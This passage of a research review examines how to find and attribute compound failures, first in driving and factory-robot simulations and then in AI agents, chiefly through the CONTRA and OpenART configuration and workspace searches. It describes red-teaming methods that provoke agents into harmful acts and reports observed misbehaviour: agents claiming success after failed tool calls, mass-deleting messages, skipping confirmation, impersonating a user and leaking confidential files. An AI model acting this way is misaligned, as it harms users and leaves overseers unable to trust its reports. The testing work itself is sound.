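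Averaged over 12 combinations of driving policies, AdvScene caused at-fault collisions in 0.97% of scenes, compared with 0.14% for the same generator before this training. Giving the tested car a distant destination, so that it could not stand still, alone raised the rate from 0.14% to 0.38%. For one pair of policies, the untrained generator matched the trained one if it made about eight scenes and kept the most dangerous. This comparison appears not to count the simulations used for training, so training may not be worthwhile if the tester needs only a few scenes.

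AdvScene searches over environments while every driver behaves normally, which is the combination the Dynasto experiments left out. The crashes it finds need no unsafe driver, so they are not compound in the sense used here. A hierarchical search could use a method like this to screen out environments that are dangerous on their own.

### Giving each level its own credit

AdvScene also generates eight versions of the extra car for the same map and traffic, and scores each version only against the other seven. A hierarchical search could similarly run several episodes in each configuration and compare the lower level's actions only with others from the same configuration. The lower level would then get no credit for being in a dangerous environment.

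A more direct method reruns every crash twice, once with the same actions in the baseline environment and once with ordinary behaviour in the chosen environment. The upper level earns credit only if the crash disappears in the baseline environment, and the lower level only if it disappears with ordinary behaviour. Both levels therefore earn credit for a crash that needs both hard braking and fog, but the upper level earns none if the braking alone causes the crash. A two-by-two test needs both reruns anyway, but they can't guide the search until it has found its first crash.

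### A formal model above a simulation

The upper level does not have to learn from the lower one. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses a formal model as the upper level and a simulation as the lower one. The model describes a worker and a robot as a set of states connected by events, such as fetching a part or pressing a button. It generates sequences of events that could lead to harm, and the simulation checks them.

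In their first example, a laser scanner stops the robot when the worker comes near, but the worker can switch this protection off at a control panel. The formal model counts a possible collision whenever the robot is running while the worker is in the shared workspace. An algorithm from supervisory control theory, which engineers normally use to keep a machine out of forbidden states, then finds the behaviour that leads to such moments. The result had 90 states and 182 transitions, and the researchers extracted 22 dangerous sequences of up to ten events from it. In one, the worker starts the robot with the protection off, fetches a part and places it in front of the moving robot.

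The formal model ignores how long events take, so it includes every order in which they could happen. This makes it conservative, and some of the sequences it produces may be impossible in practice. The simulation prescribes only the worker's actions and lets the robot react by itself, which shows whether the robot stops in time. It then calculates a risk score from the robot's speed, its distance from the worker and the force of any collision.

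Huck and colleagues tried the method on this workstation and on a more complex assembly task, both with planted flaws. They compared it with random sampling and with Monte Carlo tree search, neither of which used the formal model. Each method had 500 simulation runs, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The two-layer method found significantly more unsafe sequences in both tasks. Tree search beat random sampling in the first task, where unsafe sequences were rare, but random sampling did better in the second, where unsafe sequences were more common.

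The formal model was less reliable on the harder task:

| | Both found the sequence unsafe | Only the formal model did | Only the simulation did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First workstation | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Assembly task | 44 | 39 | 11 |

In the assembly task, the simulation confirmed only 53% of the formal model's proposals. The formal model also missed 11 of the 55 sequences that the simulation showed to be unsafe. In one kind of missed sequence, a worker bending over the workpiece pressed the start button with an elbow, and the robot hit the worker's head. The formal model did not describe the worker's body in enough detail to include this. The true number of misses may be higher, because a miss was detected only when a search without the formal model happened to find it.

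The proposals took a second or less to produce, while 500 simulations took about half an hour. These times exclude building the formal model, which supplied knowledge that the other methods lacked. Huck and colleagues suggest splitting the budget between the two-layer method and a search that uses only simulation, so that gaps in the formal model do not hide hazards completely.

Simulation results do not change the formal model, so a few harmless runs cannot make it drop a good proposal, but it also repeats its mistakes. Huck and colleagues propose learning the model from simulations, which would make the method more like a true hierarchical search but could bring back the credit-assignment problem.

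The upper layer proposes the worker's behaviour, while the workstation stays the same. It could also compare workstations, for example with and without the switch that turns off the scanner. A sequence that is unsafe only with the switch would be a good candidate for a compound failure. Because the formal analysis is quick, a tester could repeat it for hundreds of layouts before running any simulations.

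### Hierarchies that control only behaviour

Many systems described as hierarchical divide the adversary's behaviour between two levels without changing the environment. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) does this to test whether a language model will give harmful answers over a long conversation. The upper level chooses an approach for the next message, and the lower level writes the message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tested model sees the whole conversation.

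The upper level gets a higher reward when the tested model's reply is harmful and the message sent to it looks harmless, and this reward also takes later turns into account. The lower level's reward uses the same comparison of reply and message, plus a term for following the chosen approach. To decide which parts of a message deserve credit, Belaire and colleagues start from how much the message's score changes when each token is removed.

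The extra term matters because a lower level can ignore the upper one. *No One Architecture Fits All*, by Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026), gives an example from simulated attacks on computer networks, where an upper level sets goals for a lower level to carry out. In one network, scrambling the goals did not change how many times the lower level took each action. When the upper level chooses an environment, the simulator enforces the choice, so fog delays the follower's reaction even if the lower level ignores the fog.

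Shaikh and colleagues compared hierarchies made of two learned policies with hierarchies made of two language-model roles. They tested three versions of each against automated defenders, with 200 episodes per version and network. An episode counted as a success if the attacker disrupted at least one machine. The best version of each kind achieved:

| Simulated network | Learned policies | Language models |
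|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines | 0% | 55.0% |

The ranking reversed on the largest network, but size may not be the reason. That network also had no connections between its sections, so the attackers could not leave the section they started in. The ranking of the three learned versions, which differed in when the upper level set a new goal, also reversed between the first two networks. A tester who tries only one simulated network could therefore choose the wrong design. None of the comparisons included a search without levels, so they do not show whether having two levels helped.

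### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no published study that trains one level to choose environment settings and another to choose an adversarial agent's actions, then compares the result with a flat search, which has no levels. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, mentions hierarchical reinforcement learning as a way to cope with rare rewards and produce varied driving scenarios. These are reasonable motives for using it, but they don't show that it finds more compound failures.

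The closest result is that GARL, the drone-testing method, outperformed a single policy that controlled both the environment and the objects. However, GARL's adversary finished learning before the genetic algorithm began varying the environment, so GARL avoided the main difficulty of a hierarchical search.

A fair comparison would run a hierarchical search, a hybrid policy, a two-stage search and random search on the same simulator, with the same range of environments and the same total number of runs, including training runs. It would count distinct failures that pass the two-by-two test, because a raw count would favour whichever method found the most crashes with only one cause. Each method would need many repeats, since one that stops searching the right environment in a third of its attempts can still have a good average.

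## Searching the configurations and workspaces of language-model agents

In the driving and factory searches, the tester controls a second car or a simulated worker. With an AI agent, the unsafe behaviour usually comes from the system under test, so the tester cannot choose the agent's actions. Instead, the search picks a setting, lets the agent work in it, and records whether the agent does something harmful. Two methods published in the summer of 2026 do this on a large scale. CONTRA rewrites the configuration files of a personal assistant, and OpenART changes the files, tools and memory around an agent that has a fixed task.

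### What the environment consists of

*Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing the state of agents, separates an agent from its environment. A language model chooses actions, and a harness passes them to tools. The tools act on the environment, which consists of local files, running programs and the contents of outside services.

This leaves out the text that the model reads before it acts, such as standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and skills. A skill is an installable file that tells an agent when and how to use a service. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) defines the agent itself as a set of configuration files, so editing the memory file creates a different agent. Here, those files count as part of the environment configuration, because users and administrators can edit them without changing the model or the harness.

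The two methods vary different parts of the setting:

| Part of the setting | CONTRA | OpenART |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, values and persona | Varies | Varies |
| Long-term memory | Varies | Varies |
| Recent conversation and current plan | Fixed | Varies, if the agent software supports it |
| Skills | Fixed, one per test | Varies |
| Tools and connections to services | Simulated | Varies |
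| Working files and service records | Simulated | Varies |
| The user's request | Varies | Fixed |
| Scheduled tasks | Varies | Not a separate category |
| Permissions that software enforces | Not a separate category | Not a separate category |

A setting can provoke an unsafe act, for example through a note saying that the user hates being asked for confirmation. It can also determine how much harm the act does, as in the Replit case, where the agent could write to the live database. Enforced permissions mainly affect how much harm an act does. A written rule to ask before deleting anything is weaker because the model can ignore it.

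### How CONTRA searches

CONTRA copies the file structure of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users customise through text files. For each skill, a language model proposes harmful target actions, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume. The search then looks for a configuration in which the agent takes the action although no file tells it to:

1. The search starts with a fresh OpenClaw installation and an ordinary request that involves the skill. It stores this configuration and its score in an archive.
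2. It draws a configuration from the archive, favouring those with high scores.
3. A language model called the orchestrator proposes five changes, each to a single file. Its instructions are to keep them realistic and to avoid manipulation, hidden instructions and direct requests for the target action. A separate model for each file writes the new text.
4. The agent runs in each of the five new configurations with simulated tools, which are either short programs or language models that imitate a tool's replies. Another model plays the user, who can answer questions and grant or refuse permission. If the change was to the file of scheduled tasks, the agent works through that file without a request from the user.
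5. A judge, also a language model, reads the whole run, including the agent's reasoning. It decides whether the target action happened and rates the run from 1 (severely unsafe) to 5 (safe). The search succeeds if the action happened and the rating is 3 or lower. Without the rating, the judge would also count cases in which the user had authorised the action.
6. If no run succeeds, the new configurations join the archive and the search returns to step 2, for up to 25 rounds, or 125 new configurations.

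The score is h = log P × s, where P is the probability the judge assigns to the target action having happened and s is the safety rating. Scores are never positive, and those closer to zero are better. The probability of drawing configuration i from an archive of size |A| is

p_i = λ/|A| + (1 − λ) exp(γ(h_i − h_max)) / Σ_j exp(γ(h_j − h_max)),

with λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.4. The first term gives every configuration some chance, and the second favours high scores. Suppose the archive contains two configurations, one with P = 0.5 and s = 2, the other with P = 0.01 and s = 5. Their scores are −1.4 and −23, and the search draws the first 90% of the time.

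The formula can give a safe run a score close to the maximum. If the user authorises the target action, for example, the judge might give P = 0.99 and s = 5, which makes the score −0.05. The search will keep returning to such configurations. That could be useful if one more change makes the agent stop asking for permission, but otherwise it wastes runs.

Each new configuration differs from its parent in one file, but after several rounds it can differ from the default in several files. CONTRA thus tests one factor at a time against a moving baseline, which lets it reach combinations of changes.

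### What CONTRA found

Nöther and colleagues tested the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public repository. The agent, the orchestrator and the judge all used the same model, Gemma4-31b. Another judge checked whether each successful configuration was itself malicious:

| Severity of the target action | Actions tested | Actions elicited | Successful configurations rated malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
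| 3 | 810 | 33.8% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 718 | 44.7% | 6.9% |
| 5 (highest) | 62 | 45.2% | 0% |
| All | 1,590 | 39.2% | 8.2% |

Successful searches took 8.0 rounds and changed 2.5 files on average. Without the configurations rated malicious, the overall success rate would be 36.0%. At least one target action succeeded for 75.1% of the skills. This figure is higher mostly because each skill had several target actions. If each action had an independent 39.2% chance of success, then with about 3.4 actions per skill, about 81% of skills would have at least one success.

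The judge checking for malicious configurations looked only for direct instructions and adversarial tactics such as hidden commands. One successful configuration discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation. Such a configuration could pass the test, though a careful administrator might well reject it.

On a smaller set of 77 actions, the success rate ranged from 32.5% to 75.3% across five models. All five were open models of modest size, so the results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

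Nöther and colleagues also tested CONTRA and two kinds of deliberate attack on the same 309 actions. CONTRA elicited 38.2% of them, malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output elicited 7.8%, and direct requests from the user elicited 1.3%. They conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one under attack from outside. But the comparison favours CONTRA, which tries up to 125 configurations and learns from each, while they describe no such search for the two attacks. The judge's instructions also treat the user's request as authorisation, so the judge may rate an agent that obeys a harmful request as safe, and the agent would then count as having resisted.

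Four patterns recurred across skills:

- The agent sometimes interpreted vague instructions in an extreme way without checking, for example by deleting large numbers of messages.
- When a tool call went wrong, the agent sometimes claimed success or made the damage worse. After sending a message to the wrong person, for instance, it sent many follow-up emails.
- When the user's instructions conflicted with a safety procedure, the agent often followed the user without mentioning the conflict.
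- Scheduled tasks led to harmful actions more often than direct requests did, because the agent was reluctant to contact the user for confirmation.

The last pattern is plausible because nobody is there to refuse permission. As evidence, Nöther and colleagues report that 68.7% of successes involved a change to the scheduled-task file. As with the collisions in rain and fog, this share is hard to interpret without knowing how often unsuccessful configurations had the same change. The search also regenerates the simulated tools whenever it edits that file, so the two change together.

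### Whether the changes had to combine

Changing a single file produced a success rate of only 8.3%, so roughly four fifths of the successes involved more than one changed file. This suggests that success often required changes to several files in combination. In one case, the agent deleted messages after the search changed both the agent's stated principles and its scheduled tasks.

But a changed file may have played no part in the failure. Changes accumulate during the search, so a harmless early edit remains in every later configuration that descends from it. For a success with two changed files, A and then B, the search has filled three of the four cells:

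| | File B unchanged | File B changed |
|---|---|---|
| File A unchanged | Run at the start | No matching run |
| File A changed | Run, no success | Success |

The missing run would show whether B was enough by itself.

The other difficulty is that a search can succeed by luck. If an agent took the target action in 0.4% of runs, whatever its configuration, 39% of 125-run searches would have at least one success (1 − 0.996¹²⁵). Those successes would take about 12 rounds on average, rather than the observed 8. The earlier successes could mean that the changes helped, or that some actions are much easier to elicit than others. In one case, the agent impersonated a user even though the search had changed none of its configuration files.

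Nöther and colleagues do not report a success rate for repeated runs of the default configuration, which would be the natural control. They could also rerun each successful configuration with every combination of its changed files. Two changed files give four combinations, and three give eight. At ten runs per combination, checking all of the roughly 620 successes would take about 37,000 runs, a quarter of the number used in the searches.

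### How OpenART searches

In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define failure in terms of harm. Each of their 10,513 scenarios contains an ordinary office task, a workspace with public and confidential files, and a safety rule that the agent cannot see. The agent fails if confidential material ends up in a public output, such as a report or an upload. The task and the rule never change. The confidential files and the public destination are there from the start, so the search mainly has to provoke the unsafe behaviour.

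The scenarios are long, with a median of 97 tool calls, and an early change may matter only because of a later one. The search therefore plans its changes as a graph of subgoals, where each link states which subgoals must already be in place and which new ones it adds. A link can have several prerequisites, which makes the graph a hypergraph. Each round works as follows:

1. The search reads the workspace and a summary of earlier rounds, then draws up a graph.
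2. It builds a path through the graph, using only links whose prerequisites are in place.
3. A language model turns the path into changes to the agent's surroundings, and an adapter discards any that the agent software does not support.
4. The agent carries out the unchanged task.
5. An evaluator scores the run. If the score beats the best so far, the links on the path share the credit.
6. An archive keeps the best attack of each type, and the search edits and reuses the successful graphs.

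If q is the set of subgoals already in place, the probability of choosing link e is

exp(Q(q, e)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(q, e′)/τ),

where the sum covers all available links and τ controls how strongly the search favours high values. After the run, the search updates each value:

Q(q, e) ← (1 − α) Q(q, e) + α (r + γV(q′)).

Here r is the link's share of the improvement, V(q′) is the estimated value of the subgoals now in place, α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts later gains. Suppose a path of four links raises the best score from 0.25 to 0.75. With equal shares, each link gets 0.125, even if only two of them mattered. Hierarchical searches have the same credit-assignment problem.

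Chen and colleagues tested 15 agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, each with five models. They counted a success only if it passed both an automatic check for marked confidential text and a language-model judge. The success rate was 85.0% overall and ranged from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As with any search, these rates do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests agents that search the web, gives the same warning about its own success rate.

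After first reading changed material, the agent took a median of 37 further actions before first producing an unsafe output, so a short test could stop before a leak occurs.

### One surface at a time

A surface is one kind of material that OpenART can change, such as working files, instruction files or long-term memory. Chen and colleagues restricted the search to one surface at a time, with the same budget and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent's model:

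| What the search could change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Working files and service records only | 92.5% |
| Instruction files only | 81.6% |
| One of the other six surfaces only (average) | About 69% |
| All surfaces | 94.7% |

They conclude that coordinating changes across surfaces works better than changing any one surface, but the advantage over changing working files alone is only 2.2 percentage points. Working files alone were not enough in 7.5% of cases. If another single surface was enough in a third of those, no failure would have needed changes to two surfaces. The failures may still have needed several changes within the workspace, since a single surface can contain many files.

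The advantage over changing instructions alone depends on how complex the scenario is. With GPT-5.5, the difference in success rate grew from 1.8–2.7 percentage points in the simplest scenarios to 17.2–17.6 in the most complex. This held whether Chen and colleagues measured complexity by the number of tool calls or by the length of the longest chain of dependent steps.

The growth of about 15 points is an interaction between the scope of the search and the complexity of the task, not between unsafe behaviour and a poor environment. It shows that a tester who changes only the instructions will miss more leaks in long tasks. The simple and complex groups also contain different scenarios, so they may differ in ways other than complexity.

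Changing only the user's request can cause an agent to do harm. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, tested agents that operate a real desktop. For each task, a language model first proposed a plausible harm and a small, harmless-looking change to the request. The search then ran the agent on the task and used the result to refine the wording. It kept the request benign and planted nothing in the environment. Claude 4.5 Haiku caused harm for up to 72.5% of the initial proposals in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. These rates are not comparable with CONTRA's, because the first stage was designed to select promising cases.

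### Model and agent software

One of OpenART's results suggests that the combination of model and agent program matters little beyond the separate effects of each. Across the 75 pairings, the choice of model accounts for 73.6% of the variation in success rates and the choice of program for 25.2%. The remaining 1.2% comes from the interaction between them and noise. Predicting each pairing's success rate by adding the average effects of its model and its program gives a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points.

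A tester could measure one program with all five models and one model with all 15 programs, which takes 19 pairings, and predict the other 56 by adding the effects of the program and the model. The largest error in these predictions is for OpenCode with GPT-5.5, which had a success rate of 100% instead of the predicted 94%.

The program's share of the variation depends heavily on Aider, which had an average success rate of 59.1%, while the other programs ranged from 79.1% to 90.3%. Without Aider, the share falls from 25.2% to about 6.5%, based on the published rates. Aider also completed the fewest tasks under normal conditions, and an agent that does not finish its report has less chance to leak anything in it. Chen and colleagues make a similar adjustment and find that the program explains a further 7.6% of the variation after they account for the model and ordinary task completion.

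This finding is not strong evidence against compound failures, because the model and the program are both parts of the system under test, while the workspace is a separate factor. Each success rate is an average over many scenarios, so a pairing that is unusually weak in some scenarios and unusually strong in others can have an ordinary average. Many rates are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a bad pairing to stand out.

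### Simulated tools

CONTRA simulates its tools because many skills use outside services or physical devices, and a search for harmful actions should not carry out those actions on real services or devices. But an agent may behave differently when a simulated tool gives an unrealistic reply.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study's false-positive rate of 31.2% for tools that a language model imitates. If the same share of CONTRA's successes were false, its success rate would fall from 39.2% to about 27%. Imitated tools can also lead to underestimates, since the same review finds that more realistic tests show more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks.

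Simulated tools are particularly weak at reproducing error messages. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools against 50 recorded interactions with a real workplace application, half of which had failed. Tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic errors instead of the server's specific codes. CONTRA also builds its tools from descriptions. One of its four patterns is that agents do harm after a tool fails, so that pattern most needs checking with real tools.

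Long runs are also harder to simulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026), which tests simulators, cites evidence that language models predict a program's results less accurately as the number of linked changes grows. For instance, a simulated mailbox might list a message that the agent has already deleted.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes moving towards real conditions by first adding tool failures to the simulator, then using test versions of real applications, and finally running limited real workflows with human approval for risky actions. Repeating even a sample of CONTRA's successes on test versions of the applications would show how many depend on the simulation.

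### Automated judges

Human reviewers examined 100 runs that CONTRA's judge had counted as successes and 100 that it had not, and agreed with it on 98.5% of them, so at most three of the 100 apparent successes were wrong. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports similar agreement, 96%, between a judge and a human over 941 decisions about agents that use skills. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges have trouble deciding whether a coding agent followed its instructions when the evidence is spread across a long log.

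Judging what caused a failure is harder, because it requires comparing runs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran the same prompts with and without an agent's memory, and human reviewers checked the judge's decisions on 855 pairs of runs. The judge was right on 95% of the runs without memory and 87% of those with it. It flagged 161 pairs as unsafe because of the memory, but the reviewers agreed with only 81. Misjudging either run can create a false difference between them. A two-by-two test needs four correct judgements, so a judge that is right 98.5% of the time would get all four right only about 94% of the time, if its errors are independent.

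OpenART is less prone to false alarms, because its automatic check counts a run as a leak only if it finds marked confidential text. But the check can miss a leak that is worded differently. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.5 at first summarised sensitive information without copying any marked text, and the run counted as safe. After the search changed the workspace, the agent reproduced the marked text, and the run counted as a leak. Part of the apparent change from safe to unsafe behaviour may therefore have been a change from summarising to quoting.

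### Single-factor controls

Chen and colleagues describe some failures as resulting from changes that are harmless separately but unsafe in combination. Such failures would be close to compound failures, but the published cases do not show that each change is harmless on its own. In the GPT-5.5 case, the search added one document and altered a report template. Chen and colleagues report a run with neither change and a run with both, but none with only one.

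They do describe a suitable control for another type of failure, in which a tool keeps its name but sends data to a different place. The tester would keep the tool's original destination and make all the other changes. If the data no longer leaked, the new destination was necessary for the leak. They present this as a design for future experiments.

Single-factor controls are practical for AI agents. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu and Carroll (2026) gave models identical prompts and rules, with and without working tools, in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. The memory experiment used the same kind of comparison. Each study varied only one factor, but the same method would work on the combinations that CONTRA and OpenART find.

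There is also no control for the behaviour itself. CONTRA counts an action as harmful whatever the setting, so its failures cannot be compound in the strict sense. To test for a compound failure, a tester could limit the speaker's volume in software and have a script issue the same command. If the volume stayed safe, the harm had needed both the command and the missing limit. The tester would also need to run, on a speaker with no limit, an agent that does not change the volume.

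## Deciding which failures count and what caused them

A failure is valid only if the system under test could have avoided it and the circumstances could plausibly occur. Without these conditions, a search that is free to change everything can always produce a disaster. It can put a wall in front of a moving car or give an AI agent a task that nobody could finish, and the tester learns nothing about the system from the result.

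### Filters for valid failures

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn of false rejection, in which a test fails a car for a crash that it could not have prevented. They collected figures from earlier studies that had worked out who was at fault in simulated crashes:

| How the test set up the other vehicles | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
|---|---|---|
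| Random starting points, constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| Reacting to the tested car (AV-Fuzzer) | 192 | 78.6% |
| Preset paths (DriveFuzz) | 31 | 32.3% |
| Random starting points (CARLA Leaderboard) | 104 | 24.0% |

In one of their examples, the tested car is on a priority road and hits a car that has run a stop sign. They argue that this should not count against the tested car, which is entitled to assume that others obey the sign. They recommend short tests in which the tested car has to give way and everyone else follows the rules, so that the tested car is responsible for any collision.

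Real drivers sometimes run stop signs, but Li and colleagues limit their argument to normal operating conditions and leave other conditions to separate tests. For compound failures, this is a large exclusion, because it removes every case in which the unsafe act is another driver breaking the rules.

A crash can also be another driver's fault and still be avoidable by the tested car. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay stops in 35 m. If another driver runs a stop sign and blocks the road 50 m ahead, that driver is at fault, but the tested car has room to stop, so a crash would reveal a real weakness. If the road is blocked only 25 m ahead, braking cannot prevent the crash. It is better to let the other drivers be reckless and count only the crashes that the tested car could have avoided.

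A likelihood limit, which removes failures that depend on improbable conditions, should depend on the length of the run. If each of 20 steps has a probability of one half, the whole run has a probability of about one in a million, even though nothing unusual happened. The tester should compare a run's probability with that of ordinary runs of the same length.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use probability as a weight instead of a limit. Their method samples conditions φ in proportion to

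p(φ) exp(−[J* − J]₊),

where p(φ) is the ordinary probability of those conditions, J is the cost of the run and J* is the cost that counts as failure. The bracket is a smoothed version of "J* − J if positive, otherwise zero". Conditions that fall short of failure lose weight quickly, while going far beyond the threshold adds little. This makes the search less likely to drift towards extreme crashes with a single cause.

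Fairness rules, such as Dynasto's ban on collisions after an unsafe cut-in, need no probabilities, but they can discard avoidable crashes.

The most direct filter keeps a failure only if there is proof that a safe course of action existed. A planner, a solver or another controller can provide that proof. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) runs each test with several trained policies and keeps it only if at least one passes. A pass proves that the task was possible, but the filter can discard the hardest valid tests if all the policies are too weak to pass them.

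A planner can also avoid failures that a real driver could not. If it tries out action sequences in a simulator and goes back when one fails, it effectively has information about the future. It might brake before the other car has reached the stop sign, when a real driver would have no reason to. Success by another controller with the same sensors is stronger evidence that the failure was avoidable, because that controller had no advance information either.

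Whether a failure was avoidable depends on when the run begins. In the earlier braking example, the cars start 20 m apart, and in fog even the follower's hardest braking cannot prevent the crash. If the run begins a minute earlier and the follower can choose its own gap, the follower could have avoided the crash by staying more than 30 m back, so the failure is valid.

Whether an AI agent could have avoided a failure is often a minor issue, because an agent can usually decline to act. It is harder to judge whether anyone would set up the configuration innocently. CONTRA's check for malicious configurations addresses this, but a combination of harmless settings can still be unlikely. If a configuration has six harmless changes, each found independently in one installation out of ten, only one installation in a million has all six.

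Clean runs need checking too. Li and colleagues describe two cars that approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 m or less. Outside that range, a car that never checks for other traffic will still pass the test. If a run in a two-by-two test is clean only because the cars never came close, a failure with a single cause can be mistaken for a compound one.

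### Agent error or environment error

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use the search for a safe course to attribute failures. Their tool, AIProbe, needs a simulator but no access to the agent's inner workings:

1. The tester lists the settings that may change and the range of each.
2. AIProbe chooses environments by Latin hypercube sampling. It divides each range into equal intervals, 100 in one example, and takes one value from each. It then samples tasks within each environment, each with a starting state and a goal.
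3. The agent attempts each task.
4. An independent planner attempts the same task. It estimates how many actions the goal will take, tries random sequences of that length in the simulator, and backtracks when one leads to a harmful state.
5. If the agent fails and the planner succeeds, AIProbe reports an agent error. If the planner also fails, it reports an environment error.

The sampling covers few combinations of settings. One hundred samples use every interval of every setting once, but they reach only 100 of the 10,000 pairs of intervals for any two settings.

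Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe with two earlier tools, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which repeatedly alter a set of starting configurations. AIProbe had 10,000 configurations per repeat, and the other tools had 12 hours. The average numbers of distinct failures were:

| Task | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | AIProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (avoiding another aircraft) | 9 | 17 | 54 |
| Cooperative navigation (three agents, three landmarks) | 52 | 85 | 139 |
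| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 126 | 658 | 7,880 |
| Flappy Bird (flying between pipes) | 3,125 | 1,377 | 7,277 |
| Lava (crossing a grid without touching lava) | 2,160 | 213,585 | 6,776 |

AIProbe found the most in every task except Lava, where CureFuzz found over 30 times as many. But these counts include tasks that nobody could complete. The planner's results show how much this matters:

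| Task | Possible | Impossible | Undecided | Agent errors, original agent | Agent errors, agent with two planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 | 96 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 14 | 98 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 | 2,138 |

In Lava, the original agent made no errors, so all of its failures were on impossible tasks. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on more than three quarters of the configurations. The planner could not handle BipedalWalker because the same actions do not always have the same result there. The ACAS Xu figures are inconsistent. The original agent has 263 errors here but only 54 failures in the first comparison, and 483 in a third.

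The planted defects were a badly specified reward and missing information about the surroundings. They raised the number of errors in three of the four tasks. They lowered it in ACAS Xu because the defective agent avoided collisions by flying faster.

Whether a configuration is classified as impossible depends on the planner. With a limit of 30 minutes per configuration, AIProbe's planner classified 817 Flappy Bird configurations as impossible, while a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length, classified only 20 as impossible and left more undecided. Some of the 817 may be solvable tasks that AIProbe's planner failed to solve.

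AIProbe classifies a failure as either an agent error or an environment error, so it has no category for a compound failure. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that does not know about slippery tiles. If a safe route exists, the planner finds it, and the robot's failure is an agent error. But if the robot could drive the same way safely on dry tiles, the failure needed both the careless driving and the slippery floor, and drying the floor would also have prevented it. An environment error is a task with no known safe course, so it is not a valid failure.

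A two-by-two test can separate the causes. It needs an ordinary controller as well as the planner, because almost every failure looks like the agent's fault when the comparison is with a perfect plan. If the tested agent has failed in the chosen environment, and the ordinary controller succeeds in the baseline environment, the other runs give these verdicts:

| Planner, chosen environment | Ordinary controller, chosen environment | Unsafe behaviour, baseline environment | Verdict |
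|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any result | Any result | No known safe course |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Environment enough alone |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Behaviour enough alone |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Either enough alone |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Compound failure |

Three more runs for each of the 263 agent errors in ACAS Xu would add 789 runs, which is modest compared with the 10,000 configurations that AIProbe has already tried.

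### Shrinking a failure to its causes

A failing run usually differs from the baseline in many ways, most of which do not matter to the failure. Delta debugging strips these away by trying to remove large groups of changes, then smaller ones, and keeping any removal after which the run still fails.

Suppose a car hits the one in front in a test run that differs from the baseline in eight ways: night, fog, a parked van, a cyclist on the pavement, a different model of leading car, hard braking by the leading car, oncoming traffic and roadside advertising. Only the fog and hard braking matter, but the tester does not know this.

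| Changes removed | Result | Changes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No crash, so restore them | All eight |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | No crash, so restore them | All eight |
| 1, 2 | No crash, so restore them | All eight |
| 3, 4 | Crash | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 5, 6 | No crash, so restore them | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 7, 8 | Crash | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 1 | Crash | 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | No crash, so restore it | 2, 5, 6 |
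| 5 | Crash | 2, 6 |
| 6 | No crash, so restore it | 2, 6 |

The ten runs narrow the factors to fog and hard braking. The last run tested fog alone, so a two-by-two test needs only two more runs, one with hard braking alone and one with neither.

Removing changes one at a time would have taken only eight runs here. Removing them in groups saves time on longer lists. If two of 128 changes matter and they lie in different halves, the group procedure takes 26 runs instead of 128. The standard algorithm also tests each group by itself, which helps when a single group contains every cause.

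Each shortened run has to end in the same kind of failure, or the process may drift to a different crash. The process can also go wrong if making conditions worse sometimes prevents the failure. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a harder version of a test but fail an easier one. When this happens, a change that seemed necessary early on may become removable later, so the tester should repeat the last pass until no more changes can be removed.

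Shrinking also exposes duplicates, since two crashes that reduce to the same changes are probably the same failure. Li and colleagues report that 52 crashes found by the DoppelTest tool represented four distinct cases.

When outcomes are random, one clean run does not show that a removal stopped the failure. If the failure still occurs with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping the risk of this mistake below 5% takes:

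| Failure rate with both causes present | Clean runs for one decision | Clean runs per decision, for ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 24 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |

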